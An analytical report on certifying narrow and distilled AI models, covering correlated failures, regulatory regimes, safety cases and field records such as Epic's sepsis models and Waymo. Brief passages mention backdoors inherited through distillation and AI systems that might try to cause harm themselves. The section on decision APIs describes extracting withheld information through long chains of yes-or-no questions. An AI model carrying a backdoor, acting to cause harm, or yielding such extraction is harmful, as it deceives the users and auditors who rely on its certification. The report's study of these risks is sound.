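With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The students fail together on about 1 form in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third student from the same teacher would hardly help, because the first term would stay the same.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic evidence that separately written programs do not fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests, and 23 of the 27 then succeeded on more than 99.9% of a million further tests. One version failed 97 of those tests, and a version from the other university failed 94 of the same ones. If their failures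 were independent, two versions that failed so rarely would be expected to have less than one failure in common.

The mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program and that it doesn't show multiple versions are useless.

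Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Agents based on five tools wrote 69 versions of the same program, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. The table shows the number of tests, out of a million, on which at least two versions failed. Its figures come from Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

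| Who wrote the programs | Versions | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, in Pascal | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, in Pascal | 13 | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, in Python | 18 | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, in Rust | 17 | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs had fewer shared failures than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust they had about 70 times as many as expected if programs failed independently, compared with 10 times for the students. Changing the programming language barely changed the number of shared failures, which suggests that the same few hundred inputs were hard in every language.

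Language models' answers show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often if they came from the same developer, used the same base architecture, or were both accurate overall. The last finding is a problem because a hospital would naturally choose the two most accurate models it could get.

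An auditor can't assume a low value of β without evidence. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. The auditor would need about 3 million tests of the pair to confirm a joint failure rate of 1 in a million, and the independence assumption was meant to avoid those tests. A better partner for a student may be something that didn't learn from its teacher, such as a written rule that sends every patient with a saturation under 92% to a nurse.

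### Building general systems from narrow parts

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that very capable AI could take the form of a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job with bounded time and resources, rather than a single agent with its own long-term goals. Developers would build, test and upgrade these services separately from their use, so a translation service would not need to redesign itself. He expects stable products with specific purposes to be well suited to extensive testing before release.

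Drexler's services perform narrow tasks but can have broad knowledge. He says a translation service might work better if it drew on deep knowledge of chemistry, engineering and psychology. He argues that optimising it for quality and efficiency would focus all its computation on translating. This may be true while the service runs as intended, but anyone who obtained the weights might be able to use its knowledge of chemistry for something else. His proposal therefore depends mostly on controlling how services run, and gives less support to the premise that a narrow model can do little outside its task.

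*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, the position paper from Nvidia, proposes a more immediate version, in which developers record the calls an existing agent makes to a large model, remove private data, and group the calls into recurring tasks. They then fine-tune a small model for each task, sometimes by distillation, on perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The paper says serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. It also claims that systems made of small specialists are faster to debug, which is plausible because engineers can test and replace one specialist at a time.

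But the agent still needs a router, a component that sends each request to the right model. If the router sends a question about drug doses to a model trained to book appointments, neither model's certificate is relevant. The series calculation should include the router's failure rate, and the router's inputs are as varied as the requests people make.

The harder requests usually go to a large general model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends this only for the most challenging cases, including safety-critical judgements that require nuanced understanding. This may well give the best answers, but it sends difficult cases to the part of the system about which an auditor can prove least, whereas the Simplex architecture sends them to the simplest and best-verified part.

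The main objection to both proposals is that a collection of narrow parts can be as general as the single model it replaces. Drexler agrees, and his argument depends on this. A section of his report describes how covering the space of tasks with services can provide general abilities, and in the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) he writes that "automated service development is general intelligence". If a system can build a new service whenever someone asks for one, a list of its current services doesn't limit what it can do next.

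Drexler thinks the division into services still helps because people can inspect the parts, restrict the information that passes between them, and have some services check others. He also lists many risks, including help for bad actors, and says that how to avoid agent-like behaviour in such a system needs further study. His case is strongest where people decide which services exist and how they connect. It is much weaker for an agent that chooses its own tools as it works, because no auditor can examine every combination in advance. Models that are safe individually can also be combined to cause harm.

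### What a change does to a certificate

A certificate covers one model in one domain and rests on one body of evidence, so changing any of these can void it. The Nvidia paper recommends retraining the small models and the router periodically. It also counts it as an advantage that developers can add or fix a behaviour overnight, but for an auditor each new version is a different model.

The amount of work depends on what changed.

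| Change | What may still hold | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | The specification and the range checks | Proofs, failure bounds, hidden triggers, leftover abilities |
| Rounding the weights (quantisation) | Proofs with enough margin | Failure bounds, errors in rare groups |
| New chip or software | Proofs that allow for its rounding | Agreement with the old set-up on the same inputs |
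| New patients or a new purpose | Proofs whose conditions cover the new inputs | The specification, failure bounds, the detector |
| New neighbouring component | Proofs about the unchanged model | Whether its inputs still meet their conditions; the whole chain |

Quantisation is often the easiest case because the rounded copy behaves much like the original. A proof about the original still holds for the copy if rounding changes every score by less than half the proof's margin, as with a student that is ε-equivalent to its teacher. The auditor should therefore record the margin in the original certificate, since readers can't tell from "proved" alone how much rounding is allowed.

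The auditor can also compare the two versions on unlabelled forms, as with a student and its teacher. If the original has a failure bound of 1 in 1,000 and the two versions agree on all of about 30,000 randomly chosen forms, the copy's bound is 1.1 in 1,000. Rare groups of patients need their own comparison, because rounding may affect them more than other groups.

Retraining takes more work to check. If the hospital retrains the classifier every month, a fresh test of 2,995 forms takes a doctor 50 hours each month. Frequent testing also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. If all twelve versions in a year failed on exactly 1 form in 1,000, the chance that at least one passed would be 46%. Some regulators let makers of medical devices get a plan for future changes approved in advance, but somebody still has to run the checks in the plan.

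A model's specification may not suit a new use, even if the model hasn't changed. A pulse of 130 is a warning sign in a resting adult but normal in a baby, so a classifier that perfectly meets a specification written for adults could mislabel babies. The hospital has to rewrite the specification before it can repeat any tests or proofs.

Retraining an aircraft network also invalidates the stored exceptions, because the new network makes mistakes in different places. But for the systems that Christensen and colleagues built, a computer can compare the new network with the table of correct answers at every grid point and write a new list of exceptions without an expert labelling anything. Triage has no such table, so the hospital needs doctors every time it retrains the model.

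## What regulators and standards bodies certify

Regulators already decide which neural networks may go into aircraft, hospitals and banks. They all certify products with a stated purpose, never a network on its own, and most of the evidence they want concerns how the developer built and tested the product.

### Why aircraft software rules don't fit learned networks

Aircraft makers follow a software standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Engineers specify what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and run tests that exercise all of the code. How much evidence they need depends on the component's assurance level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure wouldn't affect safety.

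Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe how each of these steps fails for a network.

| What the rules require | Ordinary code | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Engineers write them before the code | The training data implies much of the behaviour |
| A link from each requirement to the code | A reviewer can find the lines | Nobody can point to the weights responsible |
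| Tests that exercise all the code | Gaps show which code has never run | One test can exercise the whole network |

The last row is the least obvious. If a programmer writes a triage rule for oxygen saturation under 90%, that code runs only for patients with low readings, so a coverage report will show if no test included such a patient. A neural network runs essentially the same calculations for every form, so testing it on a single healthy patient can produce 100% coverage.

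In 2021 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE concluded that existing aviation standards were inadequate for certifying safety-critical AI, as Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. The ACAS Xu proofs fill part of this gap because they check a network's behaviour directly against a written property. But they cover only ten properties, which is far from a full set of requirements, and most networks don't have even that many written properties.

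### Europe's replacement for traceable code

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to provide what it calls learning assurance. They must show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required on inputs it hasn't seen.

A developer first declares the operating domain. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain" and suggests that authorities also ask what the system should *not* be used for. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on EASA's latest concept paper, EASA treats this domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can show that an output occurred under conditions the developer had declared and tested, even though they can't trace it to a rule.

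The developer must then document where the data came from, who labelled it, and whether it represents the operating domain. For a distilled model, the teacher model supplies the labels, so the teacher's mistakes become labelling errors that the developer has to find. A hospital using a language model as the teacher would need doctors to check the model's answers.

The developer trains the model offline and freezes it before it goes into service. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer must preserve its behaviour, and that changing that computer requires reassessing which evidence still applies. These rules support the containment argument's last premise, that the certified model is the one that runs.

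EASA also wants a measurable bound on how much worse the model might do on new inputs. Developers usually combine testing with theory, but theory alone gives weak bounds for networks. By one standard theorem, with 95% confidence, the error rate on new inputs exceeds the error rate on n training examples by at most

√((ln H + ln 20) / 2n),

where H is the number of different networks that training could have produced. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, H is 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ and ln H is about 288,000. Keeping the gap under 1 percentage point would take about 1.4 billion independent training examples. Researchers have tighter theorems, but 299 fresh test cases without a failure already support a 1% failure bound. EASA's research project MLEAP has studied practical methods for meeting this objective.

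These requirements are not yet final. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual parts of aviation. In the meantime, EASA handles early applications through special conditions for each project.

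### Which models fall outside the aviation rules

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that aviation authorities on both sides of the Atlantic could accept. In draft, the first edition covers models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use. Developers can use it for functions that a hazard analysis puts at level C or below, but not for those at level A or B. The committee has left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to a second edition.

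The first ballot on the standard drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but ELISA's workshop slides from that month, *AI-based Tooling* (2026), gave the end of the year as the planned date.

Because the draft scope depends on how a model learned, it could exclude a teacher model but include a student distilled from it. Developers of leading chat models generally use reinforcement learning, which would put those models outside the first edition. A student trained offline to copy a chat model's answers learns from labelled examples, so it might fall inside. The committee probably didn't have this route in mind, and the developer would still have to justify the teacher's answers under the data requirements.

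The limit on assurance levels matters more for ACAS Xu. If a hazard analysis put its advice at level A or B, as the danger of a collision suggests, the draft standard would exclude its networks, even though they have a narrow purpose and are among the most thoroughly verified in existence. It also leaves out information security, so a developer could meet every objective without anyone checking for a planted backdoor.

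EASA's initial position is similar. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only learned components developed through offline supervised learning, and none at level A or B. The concept paper that EASA (2026) released for comment in June also explores reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The paper is non-binding guidance for discussion.

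According to mefby, that paper also treats artificial general intelligence as something no one can currently certify. This doesn't exclude today's chat models. mefby's essay describes cautiously allowing off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their tasks may be. It also describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step if a system clearly makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A capable general model could benefit from this proposal if its breadth made it better at the job.

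Engineers can also use an uncertified general-purpose model to help build an aircraft. EASA's September paper suggests that a software tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. A chat model could therefore draft flight software, provided engineers put the code through the ordinary checks.

### A small network before the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products and uses existing rules where it can. It distinguishes "learned" models, which no longer change, from "learning" models, which adapt in service. It will approve only learned models at first.

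Collins Aerospace was an early applicant, with a tool that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins had replaced a demanding algorithm with a compact neural network, much as the ACAS Xu engineers replaced a table. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in writing on which evidence would satisfy the existing rules.

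This is a good precedent for narrow networks, because an FAA applicant completed the hardest step, agreeing on what would count as evidence. But the tool only needs level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. We can't tell from this case whether the FAA would trust a similar network to steer.

The FAA has also criticised the draft joint standard for concentrating on the development process instead of the model installed on the aircraft. It wants applicants to set requirements for the installed model, including its expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in that figure, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and what it does outside its operating domain. Evidence on all of these would give an auditor most of what a failure bound requires. The standard's supporters can correctly reply that tests miss rare errors and that a disciplined process prevents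 some of them, so an auditor should want evidence about both the process and the installed model.

### Medical devices and their intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical product for its intended use. The maker of a triage classifier would have to state what it does, which patients it is for and who will use it, and support those claims with test results. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The decision covers the product for its stated use, but because it rests on a comparison with an existing device, it doesn't by itself set a maximum failure rate for the new one.

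Regulators can also treat two copies of the same language model differently if their intended uses differ. A company that sells the model for diagnosing chest pain is probably selling a medical device. A company that offers it for general chat and makes no medical claims usually isn't, even if people ask the model about chest pain.

The FDA has no separate approval route for devices built on large language models. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI devices, and considered those for mental health a year later. In principle, a language model could pass review for one narrowly defined use. The maker would have to show that the model's free-text answers are safe for that use, and approval wouldn't extend to other uses.

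Developers also want to improve a device after the FDA has reviewed it. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan that the FDA's December 2024 guidance describes, the developer lists the planned changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their likely benefits and risks.

For the triage classifier, a plan might allow monthly retraining on new forms from adults. It could require each new version to miss no more urgent cases than the original on a protected test set, and require the maker to keep the old version if the new one fails. The maker wouldn't need a new FDA submission for each update, but it couldn't use the plan to start triaging children, because that would change the intended use.

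Such a plan solves the legal problem of frequent updates, but a bad version can still pass the test by luck, so the plan should limit the number of attempts or provide new versions of the test. The plan also makes changes easier to approve for a narrow function than for a general one, because the maker can say in advance what must stay the same.

### Purpose and computing power in the European Union

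The EU's AI Act sorts most AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It lists software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve "appropriate" accuracy, though the act itself sets no maximum failure rate.

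Providers of most systems on the list may carry out the conformity assessment themselves. AI in products that already need outside review, such as many medical devices, goes through that review. Amendments in 2026 delayed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. They also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

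Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the EU AI Act, which began to apply in August 2025. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. No authority has to approve a general-purpose model before its release.

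Meeting these duties doesn't authorise the model for triage. If a hospital turned a general chat system into a tool for sorting emergency patients, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to meet the duties for that use. A general-purpose model can therefore pass only as part of a system with a specific purpose.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on provider duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less. This test applies when engineers distil a teacher's answers into an existing pretrained model, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama.

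A student that starts from random weights is a new model. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than about 10²³ calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video, unless its capabilities are narrow. The act counts the computing used to produce synthetic training data, which matters for distillation because the teacher model may generate all of that data.

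Suppose a teacher with 70 billion parameters writes 1 billion tokens, and a student with 1 billion parameters trains on them once. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes 2 calculations per parameter and training on one takes 6:

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ + 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰.

Nearly all of this compute goes to generating the teacher model's text. The total, excluding the teacher's training, is still less than 1/600 of the threshold. The triage classifier would fall outside the general-purpose rules anyway because it only returns labels.

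Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to which of its teacher's behaviors a distilled model has kept. A model distilled with little compute can still copy a backdoor from its teacher, or fail to refuse harmful requests that its teacher would refuse. Compute thresholds make more sense as a way to avoid burdening every small developer than as evidence that a small distilled model is safe.

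The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties, addresses similarity more directly. The developer of a model with systemic risk may rely on earlier work and skip evaluation by outside experts if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must understand the reference model well and have found its risks acceptable. The new model must not score meaningfully higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests of dangerous ability, and the developer must know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could raise the risk.

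A smaller student distilled from the developer's own model might qualify, which would avoid a lot of repeated testing. But the condition about safeguards is essential. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, students trained on a safe teacher's answers gave more unsafe answers than before, while their mathematics got worse. Low scores on ability tests would not have revealed the increase in unsafe answers. A developer should run the safety tests on the student before claiming that it resembles the teacher.

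### Distilled models in New York and models in banks

New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most powerful models to take steps such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, but it doesn't certify anything. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This would have stopped a developer from escaping the law by copying a frontier model into a smaller one, without covering a hospital's student model. The legislature has since amended the act's definitions, so a developer near that threshold would need to check the final text.

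American bank supervisors have dealt with model risk for much longer. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and called for independent validation, regular monitoring and a comparison of predictions with actual outcomes. A distilled credit-scoring model fits this guidance easily because the bank eventually learns who repaid, whereas a chat model that drafts letters to customers has no such outcome to compare with its text. Because the guidance dates from 2011, a bank needs to check the supervisors' current position before applying it to a generative model.

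### What the approvals cover

A narrow purpose helps in nearly all of these regimes because it gives the regulator something definite to review. The developer can describe the users and inputs, collect suitable test cases and define what counts as a mistake. This supports the containment argument's first and fourth premises, on the specification and the operating domain, and freezing the model helps support the fifth.

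The regimes do less for the other two. Most require testing but not a proof or a particular failure bound, and none generally requires a relearning test to find out what else the network could do. An approval is usually evidence that the developer followed a suitable process and that the product did well enough in its tested use. Makers have recalled some medical devices after they were authorised.

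The UK's *AI Insights*, which is guidance rather than a certification scheme, gives unusually specific advice on distillation. It recommends collecting 2,000 to 5,000 prompts, running them through the teacher, and reviewing about 10% of the results before scaling up. If reviewers found no mistakes in a random sample of answers, they could bound the teacher's error rate at 1.5% for a sample of 200, or 0.6% for 500. This is a sensible check on the training data, but it doesn't measure the student's error rate. The guidance also calls for rigorous bias and quality testing of the student, but doesn't set a pass mark.

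Regulators have good reasons not to demand more. A strict failure bound could keep out a device that is imperfect but much better than current practice, and formal proof isn't available for most image or language models. Still, a hospital shouldn't read "authorised" as "fails on fewer than 1 form in 1,000" unless the evidence contains that number.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Some researchers think that developers can assure general-purpose models too, by building a safety case instead of seeking a single certificate. The developer breaks a claim of safety into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues recount that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that other industries adopted them for very different technologies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases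 in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

This suits a general-purpose model because the argument can start from a hazard instead of a list of every task. If the hazard is that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, one argument is that the model lacks the necessary ability, and another is that safeguards would prevent that use. Researchers at the institute have sketched the first kind of case for cyberattacks and the second for AI systems that might try to cause harm themselves.

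Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the case before training and keep gathering evidence until they retire the model. If developers identify biological weapons as a hazard early enough, they can change the training data or methods to limit the model's ability to help with them. The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues show what changing the training data could contribute.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair answer about the method, but a developer who has decided to release a model still has a strong incentive to choose the conclusion first and build the argument to fit it. Outside reviewers would need the time,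 access and authority to reject such an argument.

They also disagree with other researchers' suggestion that successful arguments could become fixed standards. Safety cases are valuable because developers adapt them to a particular system and revise them as circumstances change. This flexibility allows safety cases to cover general-purpose models, but it also makes two developers' cases hard to compare. By contrast, an aircraft maker following a standard knows which objectives it has to meet.

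A safety case depends on the available evidence, so the limits of testing for dangerous abilities still apply. It also has to cover a particular application in a particular environment. A hospital could write a good safety case for a chat model that sorts forms on the hospital's servers, with a filter on the model's outputs and a nurse reviewing doubtful forms. The model's developer doesn't know what the next customer will build, so it would have to argue about hazards common to all uses and leave triage errors to the hospital.

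## The record of narrow systems in use

A system in use receives inputs that its auditors never sampled, so its record can reveal failures that tests missed. The record gives a failure rate only if somebody has counted the uses and checked the outcomes. Records also don't allow a fair ranking of narrow models against general-purpose ones, because a hospital alarm, a car and a chat model do different jobs under different degrees of scrutiny.

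Most of the systems described here are narrow but not distilled, so their records say more about narrowness than about distillation.

| System | How its developer made it | What is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis models | Trained on hospital records | Training data, inputs, outputs and abilities |
| Google's eye-screening classifier | Trained on images that doctors had graded | Inputs and outputs |
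| Waymo's onboard driving models | Distilled from larger teachers | Outputs |
| TypeSafe's Jev | Trained with a new design and method | Outputs |
| OpenAI's Decisions API | Adapted from a general-purpose model | Outputs |

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis. It was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk score. The model was so simple that an auditor with the weights could have proved almost any property of it.

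The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Other outside tests found values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

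Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A patient on antibiotics usually has a doctor who already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by repeating that suspicion. Another is that the comparison used non-clinical outcome labels. A formal proof about the weights wouldn't have exposed either problem, because both came from what the developer chose to predict and measure.

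Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own records. The company reported AUROC values of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then followed 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them involving sepsis, in four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

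| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and three of the four results fell within Epic's range or above it. Outside testing probably contributed to this improvement. The table also shows that a hospital can learn little from a single accuracy figure. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have missed more than 40% of Michigan's cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but sepsis was rarer there, so a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon or Emory.

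The last column concerns the operating domain. The developer advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. No model can give much warning for patients who arrive with sepsis, but a hospital might assume the 60% figure includes them.

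The figures also depend on what counts as a correct alert. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and in the table, a patient counts as caught if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. The researchers also tried counting a high score as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one true case. Both ways of counting are legitimate, so certifiers have to state in the certificate which one they used.

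All four health systems fine-tuned the model before switching it on, so each ran a different set of parameters, and a result from one can't certify another. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### Eye screening and recalled devices

Google's eye-screening classifier, which checks photographs of the retina for signs of damage from diabetes, had matched specialists in earlier tests. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses took many of the photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the system rejected any image that wasn't clear enough to grade. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images.

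A cautious auditor would want the system to reject bad images, but the clinics then had to send those patients to a specialist, often on another day, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye. Some clinics also had slow internet connections, so patients waited while the images uploaded. An accuracy test on clear photographs couldn't have predicted these problems. The study wasn't designed to measure how often accepted images got a wrong grade, but it shows that a narrow model can stay inside its operating domain and still fail a fifth of the time at the job the clinic needed done.

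Recall records cover many more products, though in less detail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2025, matched 950 FDA-authorised AI devices with the agency's recall records. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, about 6%. Diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common cause, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

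Nearly all of these devices had a narrow stated purpose, so official review and a narrow purpose together didn't prevent early failures. But the 6% isn't a failure rate, because a recall may concern only a display fault on a few machines, and a device that misses tumours for years may never be recalled if nobody compares its answers with biopsies. The study also didn't separate distilled models from others.

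### Waymo's distilled drivers

Waymo's robotaxis are probably the most prominent use of distilled models where mistakes can kill. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company first trains a large teacher model to produce safe, comfortable and compliant sequences of driving actions, then distils it into a student small enough to run on the car in real time. The student's design mirrors the teacher's structure.

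Waymo distils these student models because a car has limited computing power. They are narrow only in what they are allowed to do. Waymo wants them to keep the teacher's "rich world understanding", since a driver has to make sense of a police officer's gestures or a mattress on the road. Its safety case therefore doesn't depend on the students having few abilities.

Waymo uses the same approach for the tools that train and test the driver. *Waymo AI*, bengravell's personal summary of the company's account, reports that the driver, the simulator and the "critic" that scores the driving all build on one large foundation model. This makes shared mistakes more likely, as with two triage students from one teacher. If the foundation model represents an unusual scene wrongly, the driver may handle it badly, the simulator may never produce it and the critic may not flag the error. Driving on real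 roads is therefore an especially valuable check, because the scenes don't come from the model.

Waymo (2026) argues against relying on a single network that turns raw pixels directly into steering commands, because people can't easily understand how it reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The output of Waymo's own student model has to pass through a separate safety validator, which bengravell presumes isn't a learned model. If so, the design resembles the Simplex architecture. Waymo's argument is also a criticism of its competitors, and its own crash record can't show that their designs are worse.

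Waymo's driving record is the strongest evidence for any distilled model discussed here. In slides for the machine-learning conference MLSys, Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. It also reports that they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driving the same distance in the same cities, depending on whether one counts crashes that set off an airbag, caused an injury, or caused a serious injury or worse. By August 2026, Axios put the total at 200 million miles.

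A reduction this large is hard to dismiss, but the comparison has limits. Waymo did the comparison itself, and the "average" human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern brakes. The result depends on the sensors, the validator and where Waymo chose to drive, as well as on the student. The miles also span years of software changes, so they come from more than one version of the student.

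The record can support a claim about injuries, but deaths are so rare that 170 million miles cannot yet show, by itself, that the cars kill fewer people. Even if no fatal crash had occurred over that distance, the zero-failure bound would be 3 divided by 170 million, or about 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is higher than the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

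Waymo's argument relies mainly on design, simulation and an unusually long driving record with a known mileage, and little on formal proof. Classifying traffic signs is only a small part of a robotaxi's job, and verifiers could not prove any property of the classifiers that do it. Nobody has a formal definition of good driving either. A hospital triage model could have a similar record if someone checked what happened to the patients.

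### Models that can only decide

In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe released Jev, a model that returns decisions and never writes text. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) lists its three kinds of answer: a choice from a list, a score, and the probability that the answer to a question is yes. The developer sets the possible answers in advance. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), promises in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the model never returns an answer of the wrong type and "can't hallucinate".

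The promise that a narrow model won't hallucinate is true in a limited sense. Hallucinating usually means inventing a fact or a source, and a model that can't write sentences can't do that. Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, calls this close to a guarantee by definition, reached by narrowing what the model may do until the claim holds. If Jev sorts patients into urgent, routine and self-care, it will never return a fourth label or an imaginary drug, but it can still assign a patient with sepsis to self-care.

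OpenAI soon offered something similar without building a narrow model. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), its Decisions API became generally available on October 22, 2026, and runs on GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model. The API answers up to ten times faster than Luna does through OpenAI's ordinary interface. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI retuned Luna to make it faster and cheaper to run. The API permits only a narrow range of outputs, but the model presumably retains most of its knowledge.

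These products are also less restricted than the triage classifier, whose three labels never change. Anyone who can send requests to a decision model can write a new question with new answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from about a million, and a single request to OpenAI's service can contain up to 400 questions. In principle, someone could use a series of questions to extract information that the model would never write out. A hospital can prevent this by fixing the questions as well as the answers and keeping outsiders from using the interface.

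The email security company Abnormal measured how often such models decide wrongly. Its paper *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* reports tests of 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails, based on real attacks that are hard to catch and harmless messages that look like attacks. Every model, including four general-purpose set-ups, had to choose from the same fixed answers. The general-purpose set-ups had to return a probability for each answer.

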